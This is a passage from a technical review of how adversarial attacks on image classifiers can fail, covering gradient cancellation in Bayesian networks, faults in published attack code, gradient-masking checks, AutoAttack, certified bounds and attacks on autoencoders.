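The theory predicts the trend with width, since wider networks are closer to the infinite limit, but rounding could also produce it. If wider and more accurate networks have larger logits, more of their gradients round to zero, so FGSM leaves more images unaltered and the probabilities on those images don't change. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because it used only FGSM. It also can't rank the training methods, because Carbone and colleagues chose a different budget for each according to its average robustness.

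### The revised experiments

Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the attacks on networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. They added ordinary networks and a third gradient attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack, but left out random noise. The budget was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion MNIST. Each gradient used 50 posterior samples. The table again gives percentages of correct answers.

| Data and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
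|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Fashion MNIST, ordinary | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| Fashion MNIST, VI | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

These results are more believable than the 2020 results. PGD now does more damage than FGSM in every row, as a stronger attack should. Apparent robustness is also lower. At the same budget on MNIST, the VI figure under PGD fell from 93.8% to 50.8% and the HMC figure from 97.0% to 86.4%. The networks had different settings, so a better attack may explain only part of the fall.

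The advantage of HMC over ordinary training is still large. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD was 95% of clean accuracy for HMC and 34% for the ordinary network, so the HMC network's lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the gap arithmetically. But that clean accuracy, 91.4%, is low for MNIST, and a network that has fitted its data loosely may have a smoother output, which would make it harder to attack even without gradient cancellation.

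The pattern also fits the theory less well than it seems to. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the weaker protection on Fashion MNIST to lower accuracy, which implies that the loss was higher and the network was further from the theorem's conditions. By that standard, the HMC network on MNIST was further from the conditions than the VI network, yet it was much more robust. Their explanation can still hold if a better approximation to the posterior matters more than a lower loss, but the experiment changed both at once.

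Bortolussi and colleagues also note that the stronger attacks hardly improved on FGSM for the Bayesian networks. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because if every attack follows a gradient averaged over the posterior in the same way, they will all fail when that gradient is misleading.

### An attack that estimates slopes from queries

To test the networks without computing gradients directly, Bortolussi and colleagues used an attack called ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation. The attacker changes one pixel slightly in each direction, reads off the model's outputs, and estimates the slope from the difference:

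$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is a change to pixel $i$ alone. Bortolussi and colleagues used ZOO to attack the most accurate networks from their large experiment. It was least effective against HMC, somewhat more effective against VI and most effective against ordinary networks. They chose ZOO because it had worked on other models with vanishing or obfuscated gradients, and they suggest that vanishing gradients may protect Bayesian networks against some gradient-free attacks too. However, they kept the attack parameters of the earlier experiment, where the budget differed between training methods, so the ranking doesn't compare the methods under equally strong attacks.

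ZOO is a partly independent check. Its main merit is that it estimates the slope of the averaged prediction, which is what a query to the deployed model returns, rather than the slope of an average of separate losses. In the earlier example of two networks whose loss gradients cancel exactly, the averaged probability is 0.706 at $x = -0.1$ and 0.685 at $x = 0.1$. The estimated slope is $(0.685 - 0.706)/0.2 \approx -0.10$, which is correct and leads to the adversarial example.

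Rounding can still defeat an attack that estimates the slope from neighbouring queries. With two classes, a 32-bit computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17. Two neighbouring queries then return the same number, so the estimated slope is zero. An attacker who uses the logarithm of the other class's probability can still estimate the slope at larger gaps, but that probability also rounds to zero at a gap of about 100.

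Sampling noise can also make the estimated slope unreliable. Suppose the sampled networks' probabilities for an image have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the model draws 50 new networks for every query. Each answer then has noise of about 0.014. With a step $h$ of 0.0001, the noise in the estimated slope is about 100, which would hide any realistic signal. The problem disappears if the model uses the same 50 networks for every query.

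Finally, ZOO follows the local slope, as FGSM and PGD do, so it may also miss an adversarial example near a point where the deployed function is flat. ZOO can reveal an error in the gradient computation, but it is a poor test of whether a small gradient means that the model is safe.

### Three faults in the attack code

Feng and colleagues published their critique in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They examined a copy of the 2020 code and found three problems with the attacks.

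**Averaging the loss gradients.** The attack followed the average of the loss gradients when it should have followed the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. As the two-network example showed, the average can be zero when the correct gradient is not. The formulas in both papers show that Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues intended to average the loss gradients.

An attacker can also avoid averaging gradients. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed building adversarial examples on a single network whose weights are the posterior mean, then using them against the Bayesian network. They wanted to save computation, because a reliable averaged gradient needs many samples, but the method also prevents opposing gradients from cancelling in the attacker's calculation.

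The Bayesian network converts its logits to probabilities with a softmax. The standard loss function in the attack code is designed for logits, so it applied a second softmax to those probabilities.

Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 1 and the others 0. The second softmax turns this into $e/(e+9) = 0.23$ for the correct class and 0.085 for each of the others, and the loss is 1.46. If the network instead gives a wrong class a probability of 1, the loss is 2.46. The attacker can therefore change the loss by at most 1, whereas the correctly computed loss would range from zero to infinity.

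Feng and colleagues argue that the second softmax weakens the attack, though how much depends on the number of classes and networks. For a single network with two classes, it only multiplies the gradient by a positive number, so FGSM and PGD would take the same steps without it. With more classes or several networks, it changes how much each class or network contributes to the gradient, which can change the steps.

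The networks' logits were so large that the probabilities rounded to 0 and 1, and the gradients were exactly zero for a large share of the samples. Mahmood and colleagues found the same rounding problem in ballot classifiers. It also fits the 2020 table, in which FGSM left accuracy at about its clean level.

Feng and colleagues don't report how much each fault contributed, but two other cases in their paper give some idea. In one, they re-tested a 2021 defence by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a penalty to the training of Bayesian networks. The original attack applied softmax twice, used the gradient of one randomly chosen network, and took PGD steps far larger than the budget. It still cut accuracy on MNIST to 11.4% at a budget of 0.16, and the corrected attack cut it to 4.2%. A second softmax therefore doesn't by itself make an attack fail.

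The other case is a 2021 method by Wicker and colleagues for training Bayesian networks with robustness guarantees. Its code averaged the loss gradients and applied softmax twice. With this code, the measured robust accuracy of an HMC network on Fashion MNIST was 40% at a budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues put the corrected figure at around 6%. This is close to the figure they measured for their own HMC network, so it may be an estimate rather than a direct re-test.

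In both cases, the flawed attacks still caused many errors. For accuracy to stay at 96% or 97% under attack, a fault must stop the attack almost completely, and the most likely fault is that the gradients are exactly zero.

### The corrected attack

Feng and colleagues removed the second softmax, attacked the loss of the averaged prediction, and divided the logits by 100 when computing the gradient. Dividing by 100 reduces a gap of 200 between two logits to 2, so the smaller probability no longer rounds to zero.

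They then ran the altered images through the original network, without dividing its logits, because an image that fools the rescaled network might not fool the real one. The table compares their results on MNIST, in percent, with the figures from 2020.

| Posterior | Clean accuracy, re-evaluated | FGSM, 2020 | FGSM, re-evaluated | PGD, 2020 | PGD, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89 | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
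| VI | 97.35 | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

With the logits rescaled, PGD found adversarial examples for nearly every image, which is also evidence that cancellation was incomplete. Dividing the logits by a large number pulls the sampled networks' probabilities closer together, so the networks have more equal weight in the gradient. The attack then roughly follows the average gradient of the logits. According to the theorem, this average should vanish, apart from any part along the data manifold. If cancellation had removed every useful direction, the rescaled attack should have failed as well.

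### Whether the budgets match

The comparison has a weakness, because the re-evaluated figures are almost certainly for a budget three times as large as the original. Carbone and colleagues used a budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues state no budget beside their re-evaluated figures, but their appendix describes breaking the same models with a budget of 0.3, which they also use for MNIST in the rest of the paper. They also ran PGD for 40 steps instead of 15.

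Tripling the budget makes an attack much stronger. For a linear score, it triples the largest shift an attacker can cause. Feng and colleagues chose 0.3 because it is the usual budget for MNIST, partly because it makes standard models fail completely. At that budget every undefended model has close to 0% accuracy, so a moderate advantage for Bayesian networks would not be visible. The fall from 97.0% to 2.19% combines the effects of a better attack and a larger budget, and the paper gives no corrected figure for the same network at 0.1.

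Even so, the noise experiment, which used a budget of 0.1, had already shown that the original result of 97.0% was too high. It is still uncertain how far below 85% the true figure is.

Fashion MNIST allows a fairer comparison, because both teams used a budget of 0.1. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% under PGD for HMC and 91.6% for VI. Feng and colleagues trained their own convolutional networks and measured 6.73% for HMC and 5.50% for VI. The two teams' networks were therefore different, but a larger budget can't explain the gap.

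### Bayesian and ordinary networks under the same attack

Feng and colleagues' own experiments are more informative than the re-evaluation because they include ordinary networks. The researchers trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design, on all three datasets. Besides HMC and VI, they approximated the posterior with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons at each prediction, and function-space VI, which fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. They used ten posterior samples for each attack step and 100 for the final prediction.

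The table shows robust accuracy in percent for the four-layer network on the first two datasets and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST (0.3), FGSM | MNIST (0.3), PGD | Fashion MNIST (0.1), FGSM | Fashion MNIST (0.1), PGD | CIFAR-10 (8/255), FGSM | CIFAR-10 (8/255), PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4 | 0.6 | 32.8 | 6.7 | – | – |
| VI | 2.6 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
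| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Function-space VI | 41.9 | 0.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary | 37.2 | 1.1 | 34.7 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

Under PGD, none of the Bayesian methods has a meaningful advantage. The ordinary network does slightly better than HMC on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, though all these figures are below the 10% that random guessing would give. Under FGSM, however, function-space VI scores 43.9% on CIFAR-10, against 24.0% for ordinary training. This advantage disappears under PGD, so an evaluator who used only FGSM would have called this Bayesian network much more robust.

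Feng and colleagues repeated the tests at a range of smaller budgets to look for differences that a large budget might hide. They also varied the width of the prior, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the length of training, and plotted the highest and lowest robust accuracy at each budget. At small budgets, robust accuracy varied widely with these settings and with the random seed. They found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at any budget.

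This is the best evidence against a general Bayesian advantage at budgets such as 0.1. The revised experiments by Bortolussi and colleagues compare one HMC network with one ordinary network trained with different settings. If training settings alone can change robust accuracy a great deal at small budgets, this comparison is not enough to show that the posterior made the difference. However, overlapping ranges could hide a modest Bayesian advantage that would appear if every other setting were equal.

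Feng and colleagues credit the first negative result to Arno Blaas's 2021 Oxford thesis. Blaas compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

### The limits of the HMC evidence

The critique is weakest for large networks with an accurate posterior, the kind the theory describes. Feng and colleagues describe their HMC network as having only 100,000 weights (the layer sizes in their appendix imply more than four times as many) and say that training larger ones is infeasible without a supercomputer. They leave open whether larger HMC networks are robust. Their ResNet-18 results come only from rougher approximations of the posterior, which the theorem does not cover.

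Their sampling was also brief. They trained the HMC network on 10,000 images, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 for each. The samples are about as far apart as those of the 2020 MNIST network, so the doubt about whether the samples represent the posterior applies to both teams. It is also puzzling that the reported accuracy is 99.26% in the main results but around 96% in the appendix.

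For these reasons the experiments don't refute the theorem, which Feng and colleagues accept. A supporter of the theory could reply that the attacked networks were too narrow, or their posteriors too rough, for the gradients to cancel, but would then have to give up the practical claim, because Carbone and colleagues presented networks of this size as evidence that the theorem's conditions were approximately met.

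### Uncertainty as a warning sign

A Bayesian network that misclassifies an attacked image might still detect the attack. If the sampled networks disagree about the image, the model could reject it instead of classifying it. Feng and colleagues tested this on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They had the model reject the images it was least certain about and averaged its accuracy on the rest over every rejection rate from 0% to 99%. If the model misclassifies every attacked image, perfect detection scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and rejecting all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

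The networks were attacked with FGSM, PGD, and a two-stage version of PGD that first causes a misclassification and then raises the model's confidence in it. On MNIST, the two-stage attack reduced the score to 20.3% for VI, 27.3% for Monte Carlo dropout and 17.5% for function-space VI. Their predictions were more certain on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

HMC did better, with 60.2% on MNIST and 41.3% on Fashion MNIST. The MNIST score is above that of random rejection, although Feng and colleagues describe detection as failing for all methods. A more accurate posterior therefore seems to have somewhat improved the model's uncertainty estimates, but not its answers.

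### Which criticisms apply to the revised paper

Feng and colleagues set out to correct the 2020 figures, but the current version of Bortolussi and colleagues' paper, revised in February 2024, has different ones. It reports 86.4% accuracy under PGD for HMC on MNIST and has its own code. The re-evaluation used the older code, so each fault it found needs to be checked separately in the revision.

The method still averages the loss gradients. The revised paper defines FGSM with the same formula as before, and the journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues, which appeared online in April 2024, also computes an expected gradient from 50 samples. If the code follows the formula, the Bayesian figures come from the weaker of the two possible attacks. This fault can't affect the ordinary network, which has only one gradient, so the comparison favours the Bayesian networks.

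It is less certain whether the new code also applies softmax twice or loses gradients to rounding. The attacks work to some extent, since PGD cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 33.4% and the VI network's to 50.8%. But this does not rule out either fault, because a second softmax would not necessarily stop an attack, and the HMC network may have had larger logits than the other two, which would make rounding worse. The Carlini–Wagner attack left the HMC network with 85.9% accuracy, almost the same as PGD. If that attack used the logits directly, it would have avoided the rounding, so its result gives some reassurance.

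Random noise would have been a useful check here. In 2020, noise alone reduced an HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 85.0% at a budget of 0.1. In the revised experiments, PGD reduced a different HMC network's accuracy to 86.4% at the same budget. The networks had different settings, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a gradient attack that does no more damage than noise has probably missed many adversarial examples.

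Bortolussi and colleagues don't cite the critique in the February 2024 revision. The journal accepted their paper in March 2024, the year the critique appeared, so each paper may have been written without knowledge of the other. The page for the 2020 code by Carbone and colleagues now directs readers to the updated code and experiments, but doesn't explain the update or mention the faults. To settle the matter, someone would need to attack the revised HMC network at a budget of 0.1, using the loss of its averaged prediction and rescaled logits, and compare it with an ordinary network of similar clean accuracy.

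## How to tell a missing gradient from a missing adversarial example

A failed attack alone can't establish that a network is robust, so evaluators run extra checks. Most of these can prove that the attack was faulty, but a network that passes them all may still have adversarial examples.

Feng and colleagues made seven recommendations based on their re-evaluation of Bayesian networks. Four concern the gradient: attacking the loss of the averaged prediction, applying the softmax only once, freezing the normalisation layers while leaving random components such as dropout switched on, and logging the gradients throughout the attack. The other three apply if the network still looks robust: enlarging the budget and attacking fixed networks from the posterior, running a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack, and designing an attack for the particular model, including its uncertainty estimates.

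### Signs that an attack has failed

Random noise within the budget is a legitimate attack, so a gradient attack should do at least as much damage. This comparison revealed the flaw in the 2020 results on Bayesian networks, but it catches only severe failures. In the earlier example of a linear score with 784 weights, the worst change shifts the score by 7.84, while random noise typically shifts it by 0.28. A gradient attack that had lost 90% of its strength would still do almost three times as much damage as noise.

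Evaluators can also compare FGSM, which takes one gradient step, with PGD, which takes many. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM, and if it lowers it far more, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the surrounding region. Another test is to enlarge the perturbation budget until the attacker can replace an image with any other, at which point accuracy should fall to zero.

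In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran these checks on CIFAR-10 classifiers and also attacked them with SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at random nearby points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at a budget of 8/255, except in the unlimited PGD column.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Unlimited PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
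| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on PGD examples (8/255) | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained on FGSM examples (16/255) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0 | 41.0 | 0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

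The network trained on FGSM examples is a clear case of masking, since FGSM raises its accuracy. But the ordinary network, which has no defence, also shows a 43-point gap between FGSM and PGD, and curvature alone can produce such a gap.

The last two rows show published defences that pass several checks. FGSM, PGD and SPSA give similar results on both, yet AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for many more images. Unlimited PGD raises a warning for Adversarial Interpolation, where 4% of the answers remain correct, but not for Feature Scatter. Doubling the budget to 16/255 gives a better clue for Feature Scatter, because its accuracy under PGD fell only from 67.5% to 61.5%.

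SPSA can also miss gradient masking. On the network trained with gradient clipping, which caps the size of the weight updates, SPSA lowered accuracy more than FGSM did but much less than PGD. An evaluator who compared SPSA only with PGD would have seen no sign of masking, although the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was zero.

### Finding the fault in the gradient

Logging gradient sizes can distinguish rounding from cancellation. As in the 2020 experiments, exact zeros point to rounding, or to a step without a usable derivative, rather than to cancellation. The log should record each image separately, because the average gradient length still looks normal when 60% of the images have no gradient.

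A small but non-zero gradient is harder to interpret. When a model averages several networks, an average gradient much shorter than the individual gradients' average length is a sign of cancellation. If the individual gradients are all tiny and point the same way, saturation is more likely.

Rescaling the logits tests directly for saturation and rounding. Croce and Hein tried this on a CIFAR-10 model that classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and their improved version of PGD with cross-entropy loss only lowered accuracy to 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective. An attack whose loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits cut accuracy to 41.2%.

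Dividing all the logits by the same positive number can change the class predicted by an average of several networks, though it never changes the class predicted by a single network. Suppose three networks sort images into two classes, with logits of 10, −2 and −2 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The averaged probability of the correct class is 0.41, so the model is wrong, but dividing the logits by 100 raises it to 0.505 and corrects the prediction. An attack on the rescaled average therefore targets a slightly different model, which is another reason to test the altered images on the original.

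Differentiating the averaged prediction removes cancellation that exists only in the attacker's estimate. It doesn't fix rounding errors, and it can't help if the averaged prediction itself is flat at the image.

Normalisation layers can corrupt an evaluation without affecting the gradient's size. Feng and colleagues found this problem in a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, who used a Bayesian network's uncertainty to detect attacked pictures of cats and dogs. The study's code left the normalisation layers in training mode, in which they rescale each picture using statistics of its batch. Clean, noisy and attacked pictures were in separate batches, so the detector could have told them apart by their batch statistics.

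### Attacks that avoid the averaged gradient

An evaluator can attack each sampled network separately and then test the resulting inputs on the averaged prediction. This avoids cancellation because the networks' gradients are never added together. In the earlier example of two networks whose loss gradients cancel exactly, attacking network 1 moves the input to $x = 1$, where the averaged prediction is wrong, but attacking network 2 moves it to $x = -1$, where the averaged prediction is still right. If an attack on one network fails against the average, that is therefore only weak evidence of robustness, and the evaluator should try many networks.

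Feng and colleagues used a version of this attack on Smith and Gal's network because they noticed its gradients shrinking during a 40-step PGD attack. They switched off dropout and attacked the resulting fixed network first. They then used the altered images as the starting point for a second attack on the model's uncertainty. The network's accuracy fell to 2%.

Attacks that estimate slopes from queries, such as ZOO, also find little or no slope where the deployed prediction is flat. In the earlier variant where network 2's logit has a slope of 1.8, the averaged probability is exactly flat at $x = 0$. The model's outputs at $x = 0.001$ and $x = -0.001$ differ by about a billionth, which is too small a difference to represent in 32-bit floating point near 0.7.

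Random search doesn't need a gradient. In this example, an attacker who tries full-sized changes tests $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, and the model misclassifies $x = 1$. If the search uses only the predicted class, neither rounding nor cancellation can hide an adversarial example that it tests. Its weakness is the number of changes it may have to test, which grows from two for one input to about $10^{236}$ for 784 pixels that can each go up or down.

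| Check | Rounding | Cancellation in the attacker's estimate | Cancellation in the deployed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count exact zeros | Detects it | Rarely detects it | Rarely detects it |
| Rescale the logits | Repairs it | Sometimes helps | Doesn't help |
| Differentiate the averaged prediction | Doesn't help | Repairs it | Measures it at one point |
| Estimate slopes from queries | Helps only if the queries return unrounded scores | Avoids it | Inherits it |
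| Attack single networks and transfer | Helps only with logits | Avoids it | Sometimes finds an example |
| Search at random over decisions | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it, at a high cost |

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. One run maximises cross-entropy. The other maximises the difference-of-logits ratio:

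$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 100, 20 and 0 and the first class is correct, the ratio is −0.8. Dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change the ratio, so large logits can't weaken the attack. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

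The third attack, FAB, uses gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps a change if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification. It uses no gradient, but it depends on scores as well as decisions, so rounded probabilities can make it fail.

Combining attacks matters because each one sometimes fails badly. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% with the logit ratio. On k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the loss very jagged, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.3%, while Auto-PGD with the logit ratio reduced it to 32.3% and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

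AutoAttack can still miss cancellation in a Bayesian network. For models that use randomness, it averages 20 gradients at each step. If the model draws one network per call, this again gives the average of the loss gradients. AutoAttack's losses are also designed for logits, whereas a Bayesian network outputs averaged probabilities. One remedy is to fix the sampled networks and pass AutoAttack the logarithms of their averaged probabilities. A softmax turns these back into the same probabilities, so it doesn't distort the loss. If the code calculates the logarithms directly from the logits, it can also handle probabilities as small as $3 \times 10^{-43}$, whose logarithm is about −98.

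Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but the robust accuracy it reports is still only an upper bound. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy for each model beside AutoAttack's result.

### Indicators of Attack Failure

An evaluator can also inspect an existing attack instead of adding new ones. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic warnings, each with a fix.

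| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero or its computation returns an error | Substitute a usable derivative, or attack the logits |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random perturbations |
| Silent success | The attack passes an adversarial example but returns a later point that isn't one | Return the best point |
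| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Change the step size or add steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Silent success was a common bug. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

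They applied the indicators to seven defences, most of which were known to have been evaluated incorrectly. Defensive distillation, which saturates the softmax, triggered the warning for unavailable gradients, and attacking the logits instead cut its robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. For an ensemble whose members were trained to differ, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 cut robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. The robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all fell from 67% to 9%, but two indicators still fired, so a stronger attack may exist. No indicator fired for the two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one.

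None of the six indicators measures cancellation directly, but the last can reveal it. In the two-network example, suppose an attack starts at $x = -0.1$. The average of the loss gradients is not zero there, so the first indicator does not flag a problem. The attack keeps moving left, and the averaged probability never drops below one half. The last indicator reveals the problem because the attack fails even with an unlimited budget, although the model is wrong at $x = 1$.

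This indicator may also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues tested six models from recent publications, and it fired for all of them, on two to ten of the ten images they tried. They called those evaluations unreliable. One of the six, an adversarially trained model by Carmon and colleagues, also appears in Gomes's tests, where unlimited PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. So the warning may have reflected the settings of the unlimited attack more than any fault in the model. Pintor and colleagues also caution that triggering none of the six indicators doesn't prove a model is robust.

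### What certified bounds add

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget. For example, the linear classifier with the score $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.7$ has a score of 0.2 at $(0.5, 0.5)$. A budget of 0.03 can lower the score by at most $0.03 \times 5 = 0.15$, so it stays positive and the prediction can't change.

One method calculates the range of values that each neuron in a network can take, layer by layer. The ranges are often too wide because the method doesn't account for how neurons depend on one another. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output is their difference plus 0.1. The output is always 0.1, but the method gives a range of −0.1 to 0.3, so it can't certify that the output is positive. Failure to certify is therefore not evidence that an adversarial example exists.

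The same problem can hide the benefit of cancellation. The section on the proof used two functions with opposite slopes, $x_1 + x_2 + 3(x_1 - x_2)$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 3(x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1, 1)$ with a budget of 0.1, their average can vary only between 1.8 and 2.2. If we bound each function separately and average the bounds, we get 1.4 to 2.6. A certificate reflects the cancellation only if it bounds the averaged prediction as one function.

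When a certificate works, it can nearly settle whether an attack failed because there was no adversarial example to find. Croce and Hein report on an MNIST network trained to be certifiable. At a budget of 0.3, its proved robust accuracy is 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, which leaves at most 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The network's original paper reported 96.38% under its own attack, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

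Large networks are much harder to certify. An exact proof may have to cover every combination of active and inactive states for the uncertain ReLU neurons, and 20 such neurons already give about a million. Faster methods work on larger networks but give looser bounds. Feng and colleagues note that certified guarantees apply only to much smaller budgets than the standard ones, so we can rarely use certificates to determine whether a very wide network is robust.

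### Reinforcement learning and the choice of norm

A network's apparent robustness can depend heavily on the form of the attack, as a recent case shows. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each picture, the program drew a class from the network's probabilities or, half the time, picked one at random, then strengthened that answer if it was correct. Training took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for an ordinary network.

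On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way classified 88.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary network. Under $\ell_2$ PGD with a budget of 7.0, its accuracy was 55.8%, while the ordinary network's was 5.0%. Under sign-based PGD, which uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, its advantage was never more than 4 percentage points.

The two sets of results are more informative together because, in each row of the table, every change allowed by the $\ell_\infty$ budget is also allowed by the $\ell_2$ budget. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by at most 16/255 gives a total change with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 3.48, which is within the $\ell_2$ budget of 3.5. The table gives accuracy in percent.

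| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Ordinary, sign-based PGD | Reinforcement, sign-based PGD | Larger $\ell_2$ budget | Ordinary, $\ell_2$ PGD | Reinforcement, $\ell_2$ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 72.98 | 71.88 | 0.5 | 53.86 | 71.17 |
| 4/255 | 47.93 | 49.28 | 1.0 | 25.37 | 70.11 |
| 8/255 | 13.35 | 15.76 | 2.0 | 17.59 | 69.05 |
| 16/255 | 0.29 | 4.18 | 3.5 | 14.26 | 65.52 |

At the $\ell_2$ budget of 3.5, the true robust accuracy of the reinforcement-trained network is at most 4.18%. The $\ell_2$ attack gave an estimate of 65.52%, so it missed adversarial examples for at least 61% of the test images. It also overestimated the ordinary network's robust accuracy by about 14 points.

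Other checks support the same conclusion. Adversarial examples built on the ordinary network cut the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.3%, while a direct $\ell_2$ attack in the same experiment cut it only to 48.8%. Under AutoAttack, the two networks had almost the same accuracy, at 11.6% and 12.0%. The AutoAttack figures need some caution, because its first component left the ordinary network with 15.4% accuracy, more than plain PGD did at nominally the same budget of 7.0. The two runs may have used different norms.

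Zou and colleagues attribute the failure of $\ell_2$ PGD to smaller gradients that change direction from step to step. They argue that the sign-based attack succeeds because it ignores gradient size. But their $\ell_2$ attack also divides each gradient by its length, so size alone shouldn't matter. Reversing a gradient also reverses all its signs, so reversals should affect the sign-based attack too. The cause may be numerical, though this is untested. Code that divides by a gradient's length usually sets a minimum divisor to avoid dividing by zero. A gradient whose length is far below that minimum would barely move the image, while its signs would still give a full step. Counting near-zero gradients and rescaling the logits would test this.

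The difference was larger and more durable when the study added adversarial training to both methods. At 8/255, sign-based PGD left 38.5% accuracy with reinforcement learning and 25.1% without it, and the gap was similar under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the final AutoAttack figures were only 15.1% and 14.0%. These results aren't evidence for gradient cancellation, since each network has a single gradient and the study didn't measure whether its neurons' contributions opposed one another.

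### Autoencoders with nearly singular layers

Gradients can also shrink on their way back through a network's layers. A layer stretches changes to its input in some directions and shrinks them in others, by factors called singular values. If some of these are close to zero and others are large, the layer is ill-conditioned. The same factors scale the gradient on its way back, so a singular value near zero can almost erase part of it.

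Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, studied this in autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder has no classes, so the attacker tries to change the reconstruction as much as possible within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Their attack, GRILL, maximises

$$\delta^* \sum_k \delta_k$$

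where $\delta^*$ is the change in the reconstruction and $\delta_k$ is the change in the output of layer $k$. The gradient of this product is

$$\left(\sum_k \delta_k\right)\nabla\delta^* + \delta^* \sum_k \nabla\delta_k.$$

If $\nabla\delta^*$ has faded in the later layers, the second term still supplies a direction from the earlier ones.

The team compared GRILL with existing attacks on five autoencoders, using 2,000 images for each configuration. GRILL had the largest advantage on NVAE, which has near-zero singular values in many layers. It distorted NVAE's reconstructions 38% to 57% more than the strongest existing attack did. For DiffAE, where the problem is concentrated in one layer, the gain was 14% to 16%. Two models with milder conditioning, a β-VAE and a masked autoencoder, showed little or no gain. A third model with milder conditioning, TC-VAE, showed a gain of up to 13%, which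 suggests that GRILL also helps in ways unrelated to fading gradients.

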